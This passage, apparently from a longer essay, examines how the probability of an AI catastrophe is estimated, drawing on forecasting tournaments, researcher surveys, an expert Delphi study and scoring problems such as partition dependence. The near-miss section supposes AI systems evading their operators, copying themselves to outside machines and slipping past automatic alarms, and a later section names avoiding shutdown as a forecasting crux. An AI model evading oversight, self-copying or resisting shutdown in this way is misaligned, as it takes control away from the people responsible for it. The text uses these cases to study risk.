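Narayanan and Kapoor believe that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they do not object to such forecasts as research. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its decision to those who disagree. If it forbids companies to release AI models openly, for example, the companies and their users can reasonably ask where its estimate of the risk came from.

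According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability for an unprecedented event in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past cases, but AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class. The second is to rely on a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and the way societies govern it. The third, when the first two fail, is to ask for trust based on a good record on other questions.

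To show why a good record is not enough, they imagine two forecasters who answer questions about events of every degree of likelihood. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so it overstates the probability of very rare dangers. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

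This warning is fair for ordinary forecasting contests, where the numbers are so large because very few questions concern rare events. An organiser who asked only about rare events could detect a large exaggeration much sooner. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the rule of three would already cast doubt on the 1%. The organiser would still need a reason to believe that someone who is accurate about other rare events is also accurate about AI, which is the reference class problem again.

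Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who think it is that powerful may reasonably fear a change for the worse. People who already consider extinction likely may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure. Even a 1% risk, multiplied by billions of lives, seems to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

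A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this is also a judgement about probability and is no better supported by evidence. They could answer, as they argue in a note, that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for bans, but it is a much weaker objection to research, monitoring or emergency planning, which restrict hardly anyone.

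Defenders of forecasting add that when a government refuses to give a number, it still relies on a guess, just as it does when it leaves a danger out of a risk register. If the estimate is explicit, others can at least challenge it and, for questions about the near future, check who was right.

Treating an unknown probability as zero can lead to large losses. Assume, with invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that a £50 million monitoring programme would prevent one catastrophe in ten, and that the government normally spends up to £2 million to save a life. The programme is worth its price if it saves at least 25 lives on average, which requires the chance of a catastrophe to be at least 1 in 40,000. Officials therefore need to decide only whether they are confident that the probability is lower than that, and a record of four or eighty years without a catastrophe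 cannot give them that confidence.

If a ban on advanced AI were equally effective but cost £200 billion, the chance of a catastrophe would have to be at least 10% to justify it. Officials who could say only that the probability is between 0.01% and 5% would have a good case for the programme but none for the ban. This reasoning supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that uncertain estimates are a poor basis for drastic measures, as well as their critics' view that uncertainty does not justify ignoring the danger.

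A government that really believed the probability was exactly zero could also never change its mind, whatever safety tests or incidents revealed. Bayes' rule multiplies an initial probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

Another reader objected that the meaning of the probability depends on which precautions are assumed. If astronomers assumed that people would deflect a large asteroid that might hit the Earth, they could report a low risk and make deflecting it seem unnecessary. They can avoid this by estimating the risk as if nobody intervened. AI has no such obvious baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works. Survey organisers should therefore tell respondents which precautions to assume, as Saeri and colleagues did when they asked about a world without new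 safeguards.

### What near misses can add

Less serious but more common events can supply part of the missing evidence. Gelman (2005) describes how he, Gary King and John Boscardin estimated the chance that a single vote decides an American presidential election. There had been too few elections to count such cases, and purely theoretical models gave nonsensical answers, so the three researchers combined a theoretical model of the problem's structure with real data for some of its main parts. Gelman suggests studying other very rare events in the same way, by measuring how often more common "precursor" events occur.

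For loss of control, a precursor might be an incident in which an AI system evades its operators for an hour. If 60 such incidents occurred in three years and all were contained, analysts would know that about 20 happen each year. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, they would also need the chance that an incident escalates into one, and there would again be no cases to estimate it from. The upper bound after 60 contained incidents is 4.9% per incident. At 20 incidents a year, this gives an upper bound of 63% for the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Analysts would get the same bound from three years without a catastrophe, even if they had not counted the incidents.

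A count of near misses cannot by itself lower the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe. Analysts learn more from how each incident ended. Suppose an automatic alarm stopped 50 incidents, and another 10 ended only because an employee happened to notice something odd. Then the alarm fails more often than its makers may have assumed, and the company has been relying partly on luck. Engineers could also repeat an incident on a closed network, without the employee, to see how far the AI system would get.

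A near miss can also refute an argument for safety. If a company claims that its systems would never copy themselves to outside machines, one case of a system doing so disproves the claim. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, the chance that the argument is sound then falls to zero, leaving only the risk if the argument is unsound, which the incident does not measure.

Near misses are easier to use when the relation between small and large events is known, as it is for asteroids. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a theory of rare disasters by checking whether it also predicts the right number of smaller ones. Analysts could try this with cyberattacks, which are common and vary greatly in size. For loss of control, nobody knows how the number of small incidents relates to the number of large ones.

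The number of incidents can also be hard to interpret. It may rise because systems have become harder to control or because companies report more of their problems. A long series of contained incidents may mean that the safeguards are good or that the systems are too weak to overcome them. In the second case, analysts would need other evidence before relying on the same safeguards for a much more capable system.

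## AI specialists, forecasters and the gap between them

Governments have to rely on people's judgement to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no known link between small incidents and large ones. These estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, after months of discussion with specialists, gave 0.38%.

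If the superforecasters are closer to the truth, surveys of specialists exaggerate the danger. Otherwise, some of the world's best forecasters underestimate a threat without precedent.

### The persuasion tournament

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next combined the two groups in mixed teams, and in the last stage each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

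Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the organisers rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting what others in the tournament would answer, and they offered prizes for persuasive explanations. This encouraged people to understand opposing views, but a participant could predict everyone else's answers perfectly and still be wrong about the danger.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The expert figures below for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each danger.

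| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

People within each group also disagreed widely. Even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual estimates for extinction caused by AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. A government that consulted three or four people from either group could have heard very different estimates depending on whom it chose.

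The debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups. If each had considered the other as reliable as itself, both might have moved to about 1%, the geometric mean of their estimates. Evidently they did not trust each other's judgement that much. They could also disagree about which side had the burden of proof. A superforecaster could ask how AI would kill even people on remote islands, while a specialist could ask why a system more capable than humans would stay under their control. Neither question is unreasonable, and people who start from different questions can each feel confirmed by the same argument.

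### A closer look at the disagreement

Participants in the tournament had dozens of questions to answer, so perhaps they spent too little time on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Some of the 22 participants were AI specialists who were worried about AI, and the rest were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other, even though they were discussing only AI.

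The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that one of the top cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Bayes' rule shows why one result has so little effect. An estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means about 1 to 830. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A successful test of self-copying is much weaker evidence, because many sceptics could accept that AI will have this ability and still expect people to contain it.

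The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such harm and whether it would be as bad as extinction. These sceptics also see a danger, and a survey that asked only about harm by 2100 would make the two groups look further apart than they are.

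### Four surveys of AI researchers

Everyone in these two studies had agreed to spend weeks considering threats to humanity, so their answers may not be typical of people who work on AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led four surveys of researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
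|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% |

The 2016 figure is for outcomes as bad as human extinction. The later figures are for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline. The surveys therefore don't show how likely researchers consider extinction alone. A respondent who expects people to survive under permanent machine control, for example, could give a high figure.

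For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. The median answer was still 5% for the version about the next 100 years, but 10% for the version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, although that is only one of the ways AI could bring about such an outcome.

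AI Impacts published the newest survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, reports that the median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling of the median overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them give higher answers.

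Researchers also expected faster progress. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Expecting faster progress gives them a reason to worry more about AI even without the memory of a disaster. But the 2024 survey had a smaller sample and a lower response rate, so some of the change could be due to differences in who took part.

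The researchers disagreed with each other, as the tournament's participants had. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the answers in the newest survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that outsiders have no consensus to rely on. There is indeed no consensus on the number, but half of these researchers gave at least a 10% chance, so the field clearly does not dismiss the danger.

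Respondents were more worried about misuse than about loss of control when asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that about 70% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, while 46% saw that much cause for concern in a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. As Grace and colleagues note about the same question in 2023, the answers do not show whether a scenario concerns people because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

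### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Between 79% and 90% of the researchers invited to each survey did not respond. If those who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the medians are too high. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises this possibility about the early surveys, since people who found the subject silly may not have returned them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how the 2023 survey framed its questions and points to its links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat.

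Grace answers such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so very few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. That figure covers only people who started the survey and is much weaker evidence about the 85% who never did.

The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some recipients may have recognised the organisers anyway, or remembered an earlier survey. But in 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals. This brought in many people who had probably never seen it before, and the answers hardly changed.

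Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about the subject. But this result also makes the survey weaker evidence about the danger itself. A machine-learning researcher who has barely thought about the question is giving a first impression, and we have little reason to trust it more than a well-informed outsider's estimate.

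A fairly small difference between the people who answered the 2023 survey and those who did not would be enough to change its headline result. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The response rate was 15%, so by a rough calculation, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents gave a chance that high.

Even if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, more than 1,500 published AI researchers still gave at least a 5% chance. The survey is therefore good evidence that serious concern is common in the field, as AI Impacts claims, but much weaker evidence that the typical researcher's estimate is 5% rather than, say, 2%.

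Samples of people drawn by an interest in AI risk can give far higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard University event began, its audience gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed, but they attribute much of the difference to who chose to attend.

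Interviews with employees of AI companies have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series in which 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discuss the danger. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Such interviews can explain why some insiders are afraid, but averaging their estimates would be meaningless.

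By contrast, the AI Impacts survey probably reaches too few of the people who work on the most advanced systems, because researchers at these companies publish less than they used to. The effect on the median is unclear, since these researchers may know more about the dangers but also have more reason to play them down.

### The forecasting panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent estimates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panelists answered questions about a catastrophe that AI causes directly and that kills more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. They answered for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

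| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Readers who want a single estimate need to know how likely rapid progress is. In an earlier result from the same panel, the average expert gave 23% for the rapid scenario. According to a correction discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this was the share of panelists whom experts expected to choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it.

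The panel thought AI was much more likely to cause a smaller disaster. The median probability of AI causing an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

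Here the superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic than the experts. This fits better with the view that they expect AI to do serious damage but doubt that it would escalate to hundreds of millions of deaths. A tendency to dismiss any danger without a precedent would not explain it. The public's low figure also counts against the idea that films and alarming headlines have made people exaggerate AI risks.

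Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

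A low estimate can therefore already include the effect of new rules. If it does, as a reader of Hanania's essay points out, citing it as proof that regulation is unnecessary would be a mistake. The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assumed no new safeguards, which is one reason their figures look so much higher than the panel's.

### Four explanations of the gap

Superforecasters did not change their estimates much in either the tournament or the adversarial collaboration, even after specialists had explained to them how AI could cause a catastrophe. This is evidence against the explanation that their estimates are lower because they lack the specialists' knowledge. Specialists could reply that some of this knowledge takes years to acquire. But in the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave figures that were similar to,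 or only somewhat higher than, those of researchers who had not. Even where the figures were higher, it is unclear whether more thought was the cause, because researchers who were already worried may have thought about the subject more.

Specialists' knowledge also seems to affect which dangers they have in mind. Astral Codex Ten describes a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people who work on AI safety and governance. Those in government and policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical jobs were more concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The differences were small, roughly 10% versus 15% for a given scenario. Each group might have known more about the dangers in its own field, or found them easier to imagine.

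Another possibility is that worried people choose to specialise in AI risk. This has some support from the tournament, where about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Early survey results also support it. Between 2012 and 2014, Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people with some claim to be AI experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with about 7% for those in ordinary technical research.

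But selection of this kind can't account for the whole gap. Most respondents in the AI Impacts surveys do not work on safety, yet the median in 2023 was 5%, compared with the 3% that the tournament's AI specialists gave for extinction. The survey question was broader, since it had no deadline and included disempowerment. Still, if only people with careers in AI risk took it seriously, ordinary researchers should have given much lower figures. They may have chosen their field because they believe in the power of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, but that is a weaker source of bias than fear of catastrophe.

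The tournament's experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about dangers unrelated to AI. For extinction caused by nuclear war, the specialists' median estimate was 7.4 times the superforecasters', almost the same as the ratio of 7.9 for AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others. Special knowledge of AI alone would not explain why the gap is so similar for nuclear war.

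General pessimism can be reasonable. Someone who believes governments handle crises badly should give higher estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI alike. AI could also make the other dangers worse. Some of the 2026 panelists considered it so closely connected to them that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI, and in the rapid scenario the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. But people may also use numbers differently. One person may write 1% for anything they consider very unlikely, while another writes 0.001%. This would produce the same pattern across all dangers even if they expected the same things to happen.

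Superforecasters rely heavily on base rates. They know that predictions of doom have a poor record, that new technologies usually spread slowly and that humanity has survived every disaster so far. This approach has worked well on questions about elections and wars, where the future often resembles the past. It can fail badly when a trend accelerates, because base rates from the earlier period no longer apply. The tournament included several questions about such a trend.

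### What the scores show

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's near-term questions, but both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that by 2025 an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

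An observer who had considered the two groups equally credible on this question should now be about 79% confident in the experts, since 8.6 is 79% of the sum of 8.6 and 2.3. The experts still did poorly, because they considered the outcome very unlikely. On three well-known tests of AI systems' mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than experts to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and neither group thought those results likely.

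Superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. The group that had underestimated AI progress most in 2022 now expected the fastest progress, so general disbelief in rapid change can no longer explain a low estimate of catastrophe.

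It is harder to say how much the earlier mistakes should change an estimate of catastrophe. The panel's figures allow a rough calculation if we pretend that progress can only be slow or rapid. For someone who accepts the median expert's figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 10% chance, the chance of an AI catastrophe is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

If this person decides that they badly underestimated AI progress and raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their estimate slightly more than doubles, to 6%. Even someone who went from ruling out rapid progress to being certain of it would only raise their estimate fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

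A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% if progress is rapid and 0.1% if it is slow would raise their overall estimate from 0.14% to 0.3% after the same correction. That would still be a twentieth of the other person's estimate. Most of this difference comes from their views on what highly capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, which no test of mathematics or reading can measure.

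Accuracy on the near-term questions is therefore a good reason to distrust low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress, including many that superforecasters made in 2022. It gives no comparable reason to prefer the experts' view of what happens afterwards, because the experts could be right about how quickly AI systems improve and wrong about how easily companies or governments can control them.

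Questions about actual harm would be a better test, and the 2026 panel has supplied one. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI will cause a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Both groups thought that such a disaster, if it happens by then, has a 25% chance of coming before 2031 and a 50% chance of coming before 2035. This implies a chance of about 31% before 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. These estimates are too close for the outcome to show much about which group is the better judge of harm from AI. To learn that, the organisers would need to ask about intermediate disasters, perhaps with 10,000 or a million deaths, and find the size at which the two groups' estimates begin to diverge.

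## Severity thresholds, answer scales and averages

AI specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave much higher estimates of catastrophe than those on the 2026 forecasting panel. The Delphi specialists gave a mean estimate of 21.5% for the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe within five years. The forecasting panel's median expert gave at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. The two groups worked with different definitions of a catastrophe and entered their answers in different ways. Differences in definition, answer format and type of average can raise or lower an estimate whether or not anyone remembers a similar event.

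### How the Delphi study worked

The core research team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals from colleagues, a public sign-up form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people who received a direct invitation or a referral, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The team could not track response rates for the other two routes.

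Universities employed about 45% of the participants who named an employer, and only nine participants worked for companies that build the most advanced AI. Many participants also co-authored the paper, but they answered anonymously, and the core team designed the study and analysed the results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

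The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how much harm they expected by September 2030.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
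|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

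The full scale has eight more areas of harm, including privacy, human rights and democratic norms. A global collapse of democracy, for example, counts as catastrophic.

Participants did this twice for each risk, once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that participants may have imagined quite different policies.

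The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the last two, participants saw the others' comments and AI-written summaries of them. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

### What the specialists answered

The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
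|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The intervals overlap so much that another sample of specialists could easily have ranked the first four risks differently. With mitigations, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, which included environmental harm and inequality, but all 24 stayed above 5%. For misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control, mitigations lowered the figure by 8 percentage points to 9%.

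It would be a mistake to add these figures together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But the risks are probably not independent, and one disaster could count under several headings. The chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least as high as the largest single figure, 21.5%, but the results don't show how much higher. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this probability. They also describe 10% as a convenient reference level rather than an objective limit, since small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it.

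Such warnings are easy to lose in a summary. The headline of MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public web page, is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". A reader could take these probabilities for measurements, although the text below the headline makes clear that they are expert judgments.

### What counts as a catastrophe

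A million deaths from AI would be unprecedented, but losses of $100 billion are not unusual for large disasters. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. Two experts in the Delphi study could therefore have given the same answer even if one feared mass death and the other expected only economic losses on a familiar scale.

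The money threshold is also much easier to reach. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. At $10 million each, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the study's physical-harm threshold of one million. The researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which also counts as catastrophic, might be far above that threshold, closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

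Some participants did have money in mind, as their comments show. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would be large enough to count as catastrophic, even in a future that is good for society as a whole. Others wrote that losses from AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks had already passed the catastrophic level. Someone who believes this should put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic", and a few such answers can raise an average considerably. Participants who were thinking of engineered viruses or runaway AI systems answered on the same scale.

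In their comments, several participants put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. They had evidently added up losses over the whole period, whereas others may have pictured a single disaster. Another participant asked whether to count all harm in which AI plays a part or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. If criminals would have stolen most of the money anyway, the first total would be much larger than the second.

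The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers originally set the lower limit for catastrophic losses at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the upper limit for severe losses at $10 billion, so a participant who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

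Other studies set much higher thresholds:

| Study | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation | Five years |
| 2026 forecasting panel | AI directly kills over 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| 2022 tournament (extinction) | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 |
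| AI Impacts surveys since 2022 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Usually no deadline |

A rough calculation shows how much the number of deaths alone could matter. It assumes that everyone who gave the 21.5% figure was thinking of deaths. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster three times less likely, killing 800 million people is about 24 times less likely than killing a million, and 21.5% becomes 0.9%. If every tenfold increase makes it ten times less likely, 21.5% becomes 0.03%. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Most of that range lies between the two results, so the specialists and forecasters may disagree much less than it appears from their headline figures.

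The calculation assumes that disasters become steadily rarer with size, as earthquakes and many other hazards do. This is plausible for most AI misuse but may be wrong for loss of control, because an AI system that could kill a million people while governments tried to stop it might also be able to kill a billion. An expert who believes this should give similar probabilities for both thresholds.

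Survey organisers could ask each expert about several thresholds, such as 1,000, 1 million and 800 million deaths. The probability an expert gives must not rise as the threshold does, so organisers can easily check for mistakes. Financial losses and damage to democracy need separate questions. Organisers should also state whether harm from many small events counts, and whether to subtract harm that would have happened without AI.

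The choice of threshold also affects policy. MIT writes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is surely right if catastrophe means a million deaths, but much less clear if it means worldwide losses totaling $100 billion over five years, which a government might accept if the same technology brought larger benefits.

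### The pull towards equal shares

Even with a perfect definition, the number of levels on a scale can influence the answers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each category they see. This effect is called partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the organiser divides the possibilities. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

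For example, suppose two people estimate the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. One thinks of two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, and starts from 50%. The other thinks of seven possible days and starts from about 14%. If neither adjusts far enough, their answers will differ even if they know the same things about the weather.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of what a person believes about an event and a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. In its simplest form, with K categories and a lean of λ towards equal shares,

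reported probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × 1/K.

The Delphi scale had five levels, so an equal share was 20%. A participant who believed that a catastrophe had a 1% chance but leaned 30% of the way would report

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

| Belief | Reported probability with a 30% lean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 48% |

A lean of this kind would raise low estimates, lower high ones and leave those near 20% almost unchanged, so this objection matters little for the study's highest figures. If everyone had leaned 30% of the way toward 20%, the 21.5% reported for dangerous capabilities would correspond to an average belief of about 22%, but the 7% for competition with mitigations would correspond to only 1.4%. The finding most open to the objection is that all 24 risks stayed above 5%, since with the same lean a panel that considered a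 catastrophe impossible would still report 6%.

The 30% is an invented figure, and Saeri and colleagues did not test whether their participants leaned towards equal shares. Some clearly did not lean that way. One participant who rated discrimination under business as usual put 70% on "substantial", 30% on "severe" and nothing on "catastrophic". Another, who rated disinformation, gave the two lowest levels only 0.1% each. Fox and Clemen also found that the effect was weaker among people who knew more about a subject, though even experts in decision analysis showed it.

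*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which later repeated an influential 2003 experiment, found evidence for partition dependence but concluded that it varies more with context than expected, which makes its size harder to predict. Letting people express their uncertainty does not seem to remove the effect. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, participants gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure, and their answers still depended on the number of categories.

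In the *Fault Trees* experiment with car problems, people who saw a shortened list gave too little weight to "all other problems", perhaps because the missing causes did not come to mind. Partition dependence offers another explanation, which is that people may have started by giving each item on the list an equal share. "All other problems" would then get a single share however many causes it covered. Either way, if a survey puts AI under "other technological risks", respondents will probably give AI too little weight, and if a survey gives AI several entries of its own, they may give it too much.

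A survey organiser could measure the lean towards equal shares by giving random halves of a panel different scales. One half might use the five Delphi levels and the other ten levels, with the same definition of a catastrophe but finer divisions below it. An equal share is 20% on the first scale and 10% on the second. If the average for "catastrophic" is 6.7% on the first and 3.7% on the second, the 3-point difference is 30% of the 10-point difference between the equal shares. The organiser could then estimate a lean of 30% and, after correcting for it, an average belief of 1%.

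Replacing the scale with yes-or-no questions would not solve the problem, because splitting probability equally between two possibilities gives each 50%. Suppose an expert believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing more than 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than a million, but her answers lean 30% of the way toward 50%. She would report 22% and 15.7%. Both answers are far too high, but the difference between them, 6.3 points, is much closer to the 9-point difference in her beliefs, because the lean adds the same 15 points to each answer. Comparisons between thresholds may therefore be more reliable than the individual estimates.

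### Percentages or odds

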